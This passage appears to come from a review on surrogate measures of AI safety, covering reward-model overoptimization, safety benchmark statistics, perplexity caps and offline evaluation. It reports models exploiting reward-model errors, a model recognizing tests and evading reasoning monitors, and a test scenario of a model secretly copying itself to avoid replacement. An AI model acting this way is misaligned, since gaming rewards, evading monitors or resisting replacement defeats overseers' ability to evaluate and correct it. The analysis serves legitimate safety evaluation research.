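The probability before ranking is how often the chatbot gives that answer, among answers that pass. C equals 1 if the system picks a passing answer at random, and about 50 if it takes the best of 100 passing answers. Let κ be the unsafe share of passing answers, which was 2.5 percent in the simulation. Then:

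|P(safety hacking) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

With κ at 2.5 percent, the risk is at most 7 percent if C is 1.1 and at most 18 percent if C is 2. If C is 50, the formula allows any risk up to 100 percent. N does not appear in the formula, so drawing more answers can't raise the limit as long as C stays fixed.

The paper's method for controlling C is constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes. It first clips extreme rewards to a fixed range. Then it chooses at random among the passing answers, with each answer's probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds a cutoff. Answers below the cutoff are never chosen. The setting β controls how gently the probability rises with reward, and C can't exceed 1 plus the width of the reward range divided by β.

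In the simulation, the range was 4 and β was 1, so C was at most 5 and the formula guaranteed a risk of no more than 34 percent. The actual rate was between 1.5 and 2.4 percent at every N, and the average true reward stayed near 0.79. With β at 0.02, cPes behaved more like ordinary best-of-N selection, and the rate reached 15 percent at N = 8,192.

With Skywork, however, cPes returned unsafe answers more often than plain selection did (8.7 percent versus 6.8 percent of the time at N = 256). Skywork tended to rank safe answers highest, so picking the top answer worked well, while cPes gave some probability to lower-ranked, less safe answers. A developer therefore needs to know how safe the top-scoring answers are before choosing between the methods.

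cPes also can't reduce contamination, because it has no way to tell which passing answers are unsafe. That takes a better filter. Here the filter's average error does help, since κ can be no larger than the squared error divided by b²q, where b is the passing score and q is the share of answers that pass. With an error of 0.1, a passing score of 0.95 and 80 percent of answers passing, at most 1.4 percent of the passing answers are unsafe.

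### Reward-model overoptimization

The pessimistic approach comes from earlier work on best-of-N selection without a filter. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a case where the loss from best-of-N selection grows at least in proportion to the reward model's error times the square root of N, up to a ceiling. In the general problem, called reward-model overoptimization, pushing a learned reward higher eventually lowers true quality.

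Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more human judgments than they could afford, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a chatbot against each small model and tracked the gold score.

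They measured how far the chatbot had moved by its KL divergence from the original, which is zero if it gives every answer with the same probability as before. For best-of-N selection, KL is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 at N = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each small reward model, and this β is unrelated to the setting in cPes. The gold score starts at zero, rises and then falls. For best-of-N, it peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to zero when KL is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

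Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores. A larger chatbot started out better but did not overoptimize more. The researchers attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection picks answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may also give high scores to absurdly long ones.

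Fresh labels help with this. Under some simplifying assumptions, training a new reward model at each of k evenly spaced stages adds β × d × ln k to the final gold score in reinforcement learning. This result supports Safe RLHF's decision to collect new labels in each of its three rounds.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the number of labels affects the result. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL limit. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted with an R² of 97 to 99 percent.

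More labels therefore support only slightly more optimization. If labels limit the gain, doubling that gain takes the fourth power of the original number of comparisons, for instance 100 million instead of 100. If the same holds for cost models, a developer can't expect ten times as many safety labels to justify ten times as much optimization pressure. However, both studies used a gold reward model as the truth, so their results can't show errors that the gold model shares with the smaller ones.

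### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to KL, as in Safe RLHF. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup this penalty worked like stopping training early. The chatbot moved less far from its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no better. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

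*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. A chatbot can then earn an enormous learned reward while being no more useful than the original model and staying extremely close to it in KL divergence.

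Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a billion. A chatbot that gives such answers 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL of about 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million, one in every 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the KL falls to about 0.0003. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so its true quality barely changes.

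If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, errors above 1,000 are so rare that producing them 1 percent of the time would require a KL of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

A cost model could fail in the same way if it sometimes mistakenly gave an answer a large negative cost, because a few such answers could bring the average within budget.

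Limiting C closes this loophole. In the example, as the chatbot moves from errors above 1,000 to errors above a million, KL falls but C rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that such limits cap the gain in learned reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. The paper also finds that best-of-N selection avoids the most severe failures. Best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as before, so 256 draws will almost never find a one-in-a-billion error. But safety hacking can exploit much more common errors, as the example with a 1 percent tail shows.

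### Do real reward models have dangerous tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched automatically for text with extreme rewards and found nothing that would let a chatbot exploit the loophole. They suspect that Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall because errors and quality were related. Safety hacking in the simulation had the same cause, since the reward model's errors were bell-shaped but larger for unsafe answers.

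In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out how different kinds of error affect best-of-N selection when true quality has an upper limit. If errors are unrelated to quality, the selected answer keeps improving as N grows when the errors are bell-shaped, levels off when their tails are somewhat heavier, and eventually becomes no better than a random answer when their tails are very heavy. If errors are largest for the worst answers, even bell-shaped errors can make the selected answer worse than a random one.

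They then tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. All six involved writing code. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one combination, but in three others it fell steadily with more draws, by 8 to 17 percentage points at N = 32.

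This suggests the rise and fall is less universal than some other work implies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it an inevitable property of a broad class of selection methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but Gui and colleagues found no clear decline there with four reward models and up to 256 draws. Whether the decline appears seems to depend largely on the reward model and the task.

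One of the three models that got steadily worse was a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, the same family and size as one whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. These findings are compatible because you can't tell from the shape of the scores whether the highest-scoring answers are good. In Gui and colleagues' data, a measure of the scores' spread was no better than guessing at predicting where fewer draws would help. The correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted this very well, and so did the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs of answers.

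The equivalent check for a safety filter is to have people judge the highest-reward answers that pass it. This check covers only values of N up to the largest the developer tries. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top thousandth of scores has almost no effect until N approaches 1,000, so Skywork's good result at N = 256 doesn't show that Skywork would be safe at N = 10,000.

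## Safety benchmark scores as stand-ins for harm

After choosing a filter and a number of draws, a developer still has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to release. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from safety benchmarks, sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests a model declines. Others report an attack success rate, which is how often attempts to get a harmful answer succeed. Leaderboards often average several such results into one safety score.

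Safety benchmark scores are surrogate endpoints, and they now influence releases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence. A company that never trains on a benchmark still optimizes for it by releasing the models that score well and holding back the others.

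### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, classified 210 safety benchmarks by hand. Of these, 170 (81 percent) test only risks that the designers defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of known risks, and only two look for risks that nobody anticipated.

Testing for a harm defined in advance can be reasonable. The CAST researchers, for example, planned from the start to count deaths. But it is a mistake to treat a good result on the listed risks as evidence about unlisted ones.

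Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels. Most benchmarks could therefore miss a shift from rude answers to dangerous ones.

Only 79 benchmarks (38 percent) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Without such a basis, it is hard to know how much a change in the score matters. A fall in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23, for example, does not necessarily mean that users' exposure to harm has halved. Yu and colleagues call such scores a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because designers first reduce an idea like safety to a set of test scenarios and then reduce the model's answers to a number.

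They suggest one way to bring the number closer to harm:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are in real use

The chatbot Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9 percent of those about hate and toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05 percent of queries, and hate and toxicity requests made up 0.14 percent. Multiplying these rates gives about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate and toxicity, so a twofold difference on the benchmark becomes a sixfold difference in use. This estimate still assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test prompts, and it leaves out how much damage each failure does.

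Harm also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts resulting in injury, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model both fell short 12.5 percent of the time. But the researchers estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use it. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first should therefore consider the number of users, though a developer comparing two versions of one chatbot can ignore it.

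### Does a safety score measure one thing?

People usually assume that a higher safety score means a model has more of a single quality. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether results on HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, reflect one trait, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Four of the leaderboard's five datasets might measure that trait. Three of them could no longer distinguish between models, because almost every model passed almost every item and the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 percent. That left only HarmBench, the collection of adversarial prompts also used in the tests of RAD, which had an average pass rate of 67 percent. Such saturation is common. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used AI benchmarks.

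The researchers had results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts. They analyzed them with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form here, it assumes that each model has one underlying ability:

P(model passes item) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. As before, σ turns any number into a probability. If one trait explains the results, a model's θ should be enough to predict which items it passes. To test this, the researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They then repeated this with several abilities per model instead of one.

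The best one-trait version gave the actual results a typical probability of 72 percent. A version with three traits reached 77 percent. Its traits were the abilities to refuse direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Splitting the prompts into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and harassment, worked about as well.

The abilities to refuse direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.79, but copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized, rather than on whether it recognizes a request as harmful. When they removed the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted better than one, but only slightly (about 76 against 75 percent).

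The audit therefore undermines the copyright part of the score much more than the rest. But copyright makes up 100 of the 398 prompts, enough that gains there can hide a serious decline elsewhere. If an update makes a chatbot refuse 30 more copyright prompts but 15 fewer of the 56 prompts about chemical and biological harm, its pass rate rises by almost four percentage points.

Mixing traits can also distort comparisons between companies. After matching OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, the researchers found 13 items that one company's models still passed more often. Only one remained when they matched the models separately within each of the three kinds of prompt. They caution that this second matching could have hidden real differences, because it used the same items they were testing. The comparison also included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and two language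 models, not people, judged the answers.

Measuring a single trait, even perfectly, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a score to predict harm. Showing that a score predicts harm would require evidence from many model changes that the score and real harm change together, which is called trial-level surrogacy.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a model passes every prompt in a benchmark. Kaur calculates how much this should reassure anyone. If the model's true harm rate is p and the n prompts are independent, the chance of a clean result anyway is:

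false certification = (1 − p)^n

If a model responds harmfully to 1 percent of prompts, testing it on 299 prompts is enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses just below 5 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the model would pass a test of 520 prompts, the size of the popular benchmark AdvBench, 59 percent of the time.

A clean result can also help choose between two possible harm rates. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result is under each. For 520 clean prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it is:

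(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. If a developer at first thought the two rates equally likely, the clean run would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 44 percent. If the rates were 1 and 0.5 percent, the same run would lower that probability to 7 percent.

The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as harm becomes rarer:

| Harm rate | Prompts to keep false certification below 5% | Prompts to shift the odds tenfold against this rate, compared with half of it |
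|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Such benchmarks are therefore useful for measuring harms that occur once in a hundred answers, but of very little use for those that occur once in ten thousand.

Kaur presents this partly as a defense of benchmarks against critics who consider them close to worthless. For common harms, a result with no failures is strong evidence, stronger than a single failure. If the possible failure rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, one failure in 520 prompts favors the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. For rare harms, a single failure is stronger evidence than a result with no failures.

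A benchmark can be large enough to show that a chatbot rarely does harm but too small to show that it is safer than the one it replaces. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts for each, the chance is 23 percent.

These figures all assume that the prompts are independent, and benchmark designers often write many prompts from a few templates. A model that handles one version of a trick will probably handle the others. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with this formula:

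effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The chance that a model with a 1 percent harm rate gets a clean result then rises from 0.5 percent to roughly 21 percent. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result less informative.

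Benchmark prompts may also differ from what people type. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison can't show how closely the benchmarks match what people trying to do harm type.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a list of prompts. If a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptably safe one 10 percent of the time, failing to break a model lowers the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1 percent. But if the campaign would break the safe model 85 percent of the time, failure would lower the odds by only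 a third.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the developer also knows how often the same attack works on a model known to be dangerous and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur notes that laboratories often build models known to be dangerous but almost never publish the attack's success rate on them.

### Models that recognize tests

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user, whereas a drug acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial.

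Suppose a chatbot does harm in 1 percent of real conversations, but it recognizes four out of five test prompts and always answers those safely. Its measured harm rate is 0.2 percent, and its chance of answering 299 test prompts without doing harm rises from 5 percent to 55 percent. If it recognizes every test prompt, adding more prompts doesn't help detect the harm.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become even more aware of testing and training. Signs that a model recognizes a test make a good score weaker evidence of safety, but how much weaker is unknown, because a model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior.

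Tests can also be unrealistic in ways that matter even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticize tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. In one of their examples, the model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it would. An agent at work would have to piece this together from lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a colleague's email about the new version, and it would also have tools it could use to act.

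They argue that answers to the first kind of prompt are unlikely to represent behavior in the second kind of situation, because the inputs, available actions, interaction with the surroundings and internal processing all differ. They call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Even so, a company that wants to know how an agent will behave with access to its files should probably test one that has file access.

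### When a model fails its tests

Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its top models that month, and that its leaders said the pause had "a real competitive cost."

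The case for stopping is that releasing an unsafe model is worse than delaying a safe one. In Kaur's example it is 100 times as bad, so the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 in 100. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold would take 915 prompts without a harmful response if an unsafe model's harm rate is 1 percent, or 9,204 if it is 0.1 percent. A model that has visibly failed is far from meeting this standard.

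The case against relying on this kind of decision is that a developer whose model fails will change it and test again, and each attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. If each unsafe version has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40 percent. This is best-of-N selection again, applied to models instead of answers. Repeated testing could also favor models that recognize the tests, since those are more likely to pass.

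There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released two months later. Its developers may have fixed the problems. But its system card reports signs that the model recognized when it was being tested, which makes the two possibilities harder to tell apart. Tests that the developers had not used while fixing the model would help distinguish them.

### A limit on perplexity

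In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes a different kind of surrogate, one that limits how capable a model may become instead of measuring its behavior. The surrogate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.69 means a probability of 50 percent.

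OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and they began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Companies would agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

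The limit is attractive because nobody has to list the dangers in advance, as the designers of most safety benchmarks do. It works more like a cap on the dose of a drug whose side effects are still unknown. It might also be urgent, because Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

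Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but objects that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that a third, o3, scores 149 with roughly the same loss.

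This resembles gamma interferon, which prevented infections without changing the surrogate that researchers had considered using. The gap between surrogate and outcome can persist for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and its models improved a great deal in that time.

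Kaplan fears that a limit would also change how companies behave. If they can't lower the loss, they have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance very quickly once the limit rises.

The companies' numbers aren't comparable either, because each measures loss on its own private code. Even on the same text, loss per token depends on how a model divides words into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.77. Dividing total loss by the number of characters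 instead would remove the effect of tokenization.

Pachocki acknowledges some of these weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of later training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could cheat by making a capable model look worse than it is. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

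Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway, if a reasonable third party enforces it. They think an outside body could easily build a shared test set, and that even a temporary delay would allow more time for safety work. They see the neglect of reinforcement learning as a reason to add further limits rather than reject this one. They would also restrict research into better training methods, so that companies couldn't stockpile advances while they wait.

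## Whether offline test scores predict outcomes in use

Safety benchmarks and limits on perplexity are useful only if scores measured before release predict what happens afterwards. Many companies can check this for their own products because they already run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version. If a company also scored both versions before release, each A/B test provides a pair of numbers, the change in score and the change in outcome. With enough of these pairs, the company can apply the tests that medical statisticians developed for surrogate endpoints.

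Several studies from 2026 test whether offline scores predict outcomes in use, or do something close to it. Most of the outcomes they measure are engagement, customer satisfaction or code quality, not harm. The studies show how to test a safety score, but they don't show that any safety score would predict harm in use.

### Four meanings of "valid"

Schultzberg separates four claims that people make when they call an offline test valid:

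| Level | What the evidence compares | What the claim means |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Individual answers | The grader agrees with people about which answers are good |
| Cross-system | Different models | The test ranks models the way people do |
| Unit | Users within one experiment | The score accounts for the whole effect of a change on users' outcomes |
| Trial | Many changes to a product | A change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome |

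Developers usually check the output level, often by comparing an AI judge's grades with human ones, but a launch decision depends on the trial level. Suppose a support chatbot's judge agrees perfectly with human raters about whether each reply is correct. A new prompt makes more of the replies correct but doubles their length, and customers give up reading and phone the company instead. The chatbot solves a smaller share of problems after the launch, even though the judge graded every reply accurately.

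Unit-level surrogacy wouldn't answer the question either, because a test can have it without having trial-level surrogacy. Schultzberg proves this and the converse by constructing an example of each.

In one example, every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points, and a coin toss for each change determines whether a higher score helps or hurts users. Within each experiment, the change affects users only through the score, so unit-level surrogacy holds exactly. But a developer who sees the score rise still can't tell whether users gained or lost.

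In the other, every change raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, so the developer can read the effect on users from the score. Each user's score and outcome also vary at random, independently of each other. A single user's score is therefore only a rough guide to how much the change helped. Knowing which version the user had still improves the prediction of their outcome, so unit-level surrogacy fails, even though the test is perfect for deciding what to launch.

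### How noise hides a good test

Suppose the chatbot's developer has records of 200 past changes. In Schultzberg's main example, the changes' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on the test score and 0.3 points on the share of problems solved. The true R² between the two effects is 0.6.

The developer sees only estimates of these effects. The offline test has a standard error of 1 point, because it uses a limited number of questions, and the A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points, because it includes a limited number of users. The reliability of each measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences:

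score: 2² ÷ (2² + 1²) = 0.8

outcome: 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.5

observed R² = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A developer who saw 0.24 might discard a useful test. The same kind of noise probably lowered the R² for hip fractures in the bone density trials.

The correction works because noise inflates both variances but does not change the covariance, provided the two sets of errors are unrelated. R² is the squared covariance, here 0.216, divided by the product of the two variances. With the observed variances of 5 and 0.18, R² is 0.24. Subtracting the known noise reduces the variances to 4 and 0.09, which raises R² to 0.6.

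The corrected figure is still imprecise. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the estimate was typically off by about 0.17. The errors in the score and the outcome may also be correlated, for example if the company calculates both from the same user sessions. When that correlation was 0.5, the method gave an average R² of 0.98 when the true value was 0.6.

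Mixing different kinds of change can produce a correlation that is absent within each kind. Suppose new prompts have little effect on either the score or the outcome, while new models tend to raise both. Schultzberg shows that two such groups can have a combined R² of 0.81 even if the score predicts nothing within either group. The developer would then trust the score when choosing between two prompts, even though it doesn't predict which will do better. To avoid this, the developer has to define the groups before looking at the results.

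### Ship, test or kill

Once the developer has corrected for noise, the example gives this prediction for a new change, in percentage points:

expected change in outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (change in score − 0.5)

True effects scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If the developer accepts a 10 percent risk of launching a change that doesn't help, the rule is:

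- Ship the change if the score rises by at least 2.94 points.
- Kill it if the score falls by at least 3.02 points.
- Run an A/B test otherwise.

When the offline score rises by 2.94 points, the expected gain in use is 0.28 points. That is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so there is a 10 percent chance that the true effect is zero or negative. This shipping threshold is a version of the surrogate threshold effect that also allows for noise in the new change's score. Under this rule, 14 percent of changes ship and 6 percent are rejected, leaving about four-fifths undecided. Halving the noise in the offline test would lower the shipping threshold to 2.36 points.

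A 10 percent risk is high for a safety decision. Lowering the limit to 1 percent raises the shipping threshold in this example to about 5.4 points, which fewer than 2 percent of changes would reach.

The calculation also assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. Schultzberg simulated a product where one change in five followed a different, weaker relationship between score and outcome. The estimated R² was close to the true value, but 26 percent of the shipped changes did not help, compared with an intended maximum of 10 percent.

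### A judge that treats two versions differently

Suppose the old chatbot answers 63 percent of test questions correctly and the new one 65 percent. An AI judge recognizes 90 percent of the old chatbot's correct answers and mistakenly passes 5 percent of its wrong ones. It is slightly worse at recognizing correct answers in the new chatbot's style and catches only 87 percent of them:

old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

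new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real improvement of 2 points appears as a decline of 0.25 points. Adding test questions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

If the judge had been equally accurate on both versions, its grades would have shown an improvement of 1.7 points. Shrinking the measured improvement this way doesn't affect R² when the shrinkage is the same for every change. Equal accuracy on the two versions therefore matters more than high average agreement with human raters. To check for equal accuracy, the developer needs human grades for answers from both versions. If the developer knows only that the judge's error rates differ by no more than 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

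Relying on a safety judge is dangerous when a new chatbot's harmful answers are harder to recognize, and training against a cost model can produce such a chatbot.

### Results from real products

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that ran 32,487 experiments on its headlines between 2013 and 2015. For about six months, visitors did not get headlines at random, and *TEA-Time* (2026) traces this to a caching fault that served one headline at a time. Schultzberg used part of the archive and removed the affected experiments and those with too few readers, which left 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

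The ratings barely predicted outcomes, with an R² of 0.023 even after correction for noise. The rule would have let a headline ship without a live test only if its rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test. This shows that the rule can avoid relying on a bad surrogate. The result is weak evidence about AI evaluations in general, because people wrote the headlines and readers don't necessarily click on clear ones.

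In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) used the same archive to study whether language models could stand in for human readers. The models' raw responses recovered only 39 percent of the effect on people, but calibrating them against human data recovered the rest.

Other companies have found stronger relationships. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested ten variants of a chatbot that helps customers of the bank Nubank find missing cards. The variants with the largest drops in offline failures, about 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gains in customer satisfaction. A variant that barely improved in offline tests raised satisfaction only slightly.

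Ten variants is a small sample, though, and the company had already used the offline scores to screen out unpromising ones. The original chatbot could only look up information or transfer the customer to a person, while later variants could track a delivery and reissue a card. Predicting the effect of such large changes is easier than choosing between two similar versions.

The largest study, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), is from Meta. The researchers had each version of an assistant continue the same 4,832 conversations. A classifier estimated how likely the user was to return within six hours, and a formula fitted to earlier A/B tests converted differences in these estimates between versions into predicted changes in engagement. The researchers then froze the formula and tested its predictions against eight later experiments, which contained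 113 comparisons between versions.

The measure of success was F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that the method predicted. The calibrated method scored 81 percent and never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction. The classifier's raw score reached only 34 percent and got the direction wrong 31 times, so most of the success came from calibrating against live results. Agreement with live results was weaker when the two versions used models of similar capability. The researchers use the method only to choose which versions to test live.

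Tests on fixed conversations also don't measure how people react to a new model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users change their prompts when the model changes, so the version that wins on a fixed set of prompts may lose in an A/B test. For example, if people trust a better chatbot with riskier medical questions, harm could rise even though it answers every old question more safely.

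### Random audits

A company that adopts the shipping rule stops running A/B tests on the changes with the largest score gains, so it stops learning whether large gains still help users. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any failure rate among the changes shipped without a test, because the data include no outcomes for those changes.

In one simulation, the offline score predicted outcomes well for six rounds of development. From the seventh round on, true score gains beyond 2 points slightly reduced the benefit, as might happen if developers had learned to exploit the test. The simulated company considered 150 changes per round and shipped about 19. The share of shipped changes that did not help rose to 31 percent, three times the promised limit. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs.

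The solution is to still run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship. When the simulated company audited 40 percent of them this way, it detected the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically after three or four rounds. Such an audit resembles the confirmatory trial of a drug approved on a surrogate endpoint, except that it covers only a sample of the company's launches.

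The launches to audit have to be chosen at random, because developers might otherwise avoid the ones they had doubts about. An audit need not delay a launch, since the company can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one. But an audit rate of 40 percent gives up much of the saving from skipping A/B tests, and Schultzberg leaves open what the best rate is.

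### Hidden endpoints for coding agents

Sometimes a developer can keep the true outcome secret from both the system and its grader. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* with AI agents that write software tests. Each agent received a program with a known bug and had to write a test that failed because of the bug and would pass once someone fixed the bug. The agent could run its test on the faulty program to see whether the test failed, but never saw the fix.

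The researchers call their hidden outcome a sealed endpoint. They ran each test on the repaired program to see whether it now passed, then reran it to check that the result was repeatable. They also applied an unrelated change to the faulty program and checked that the test still failed.

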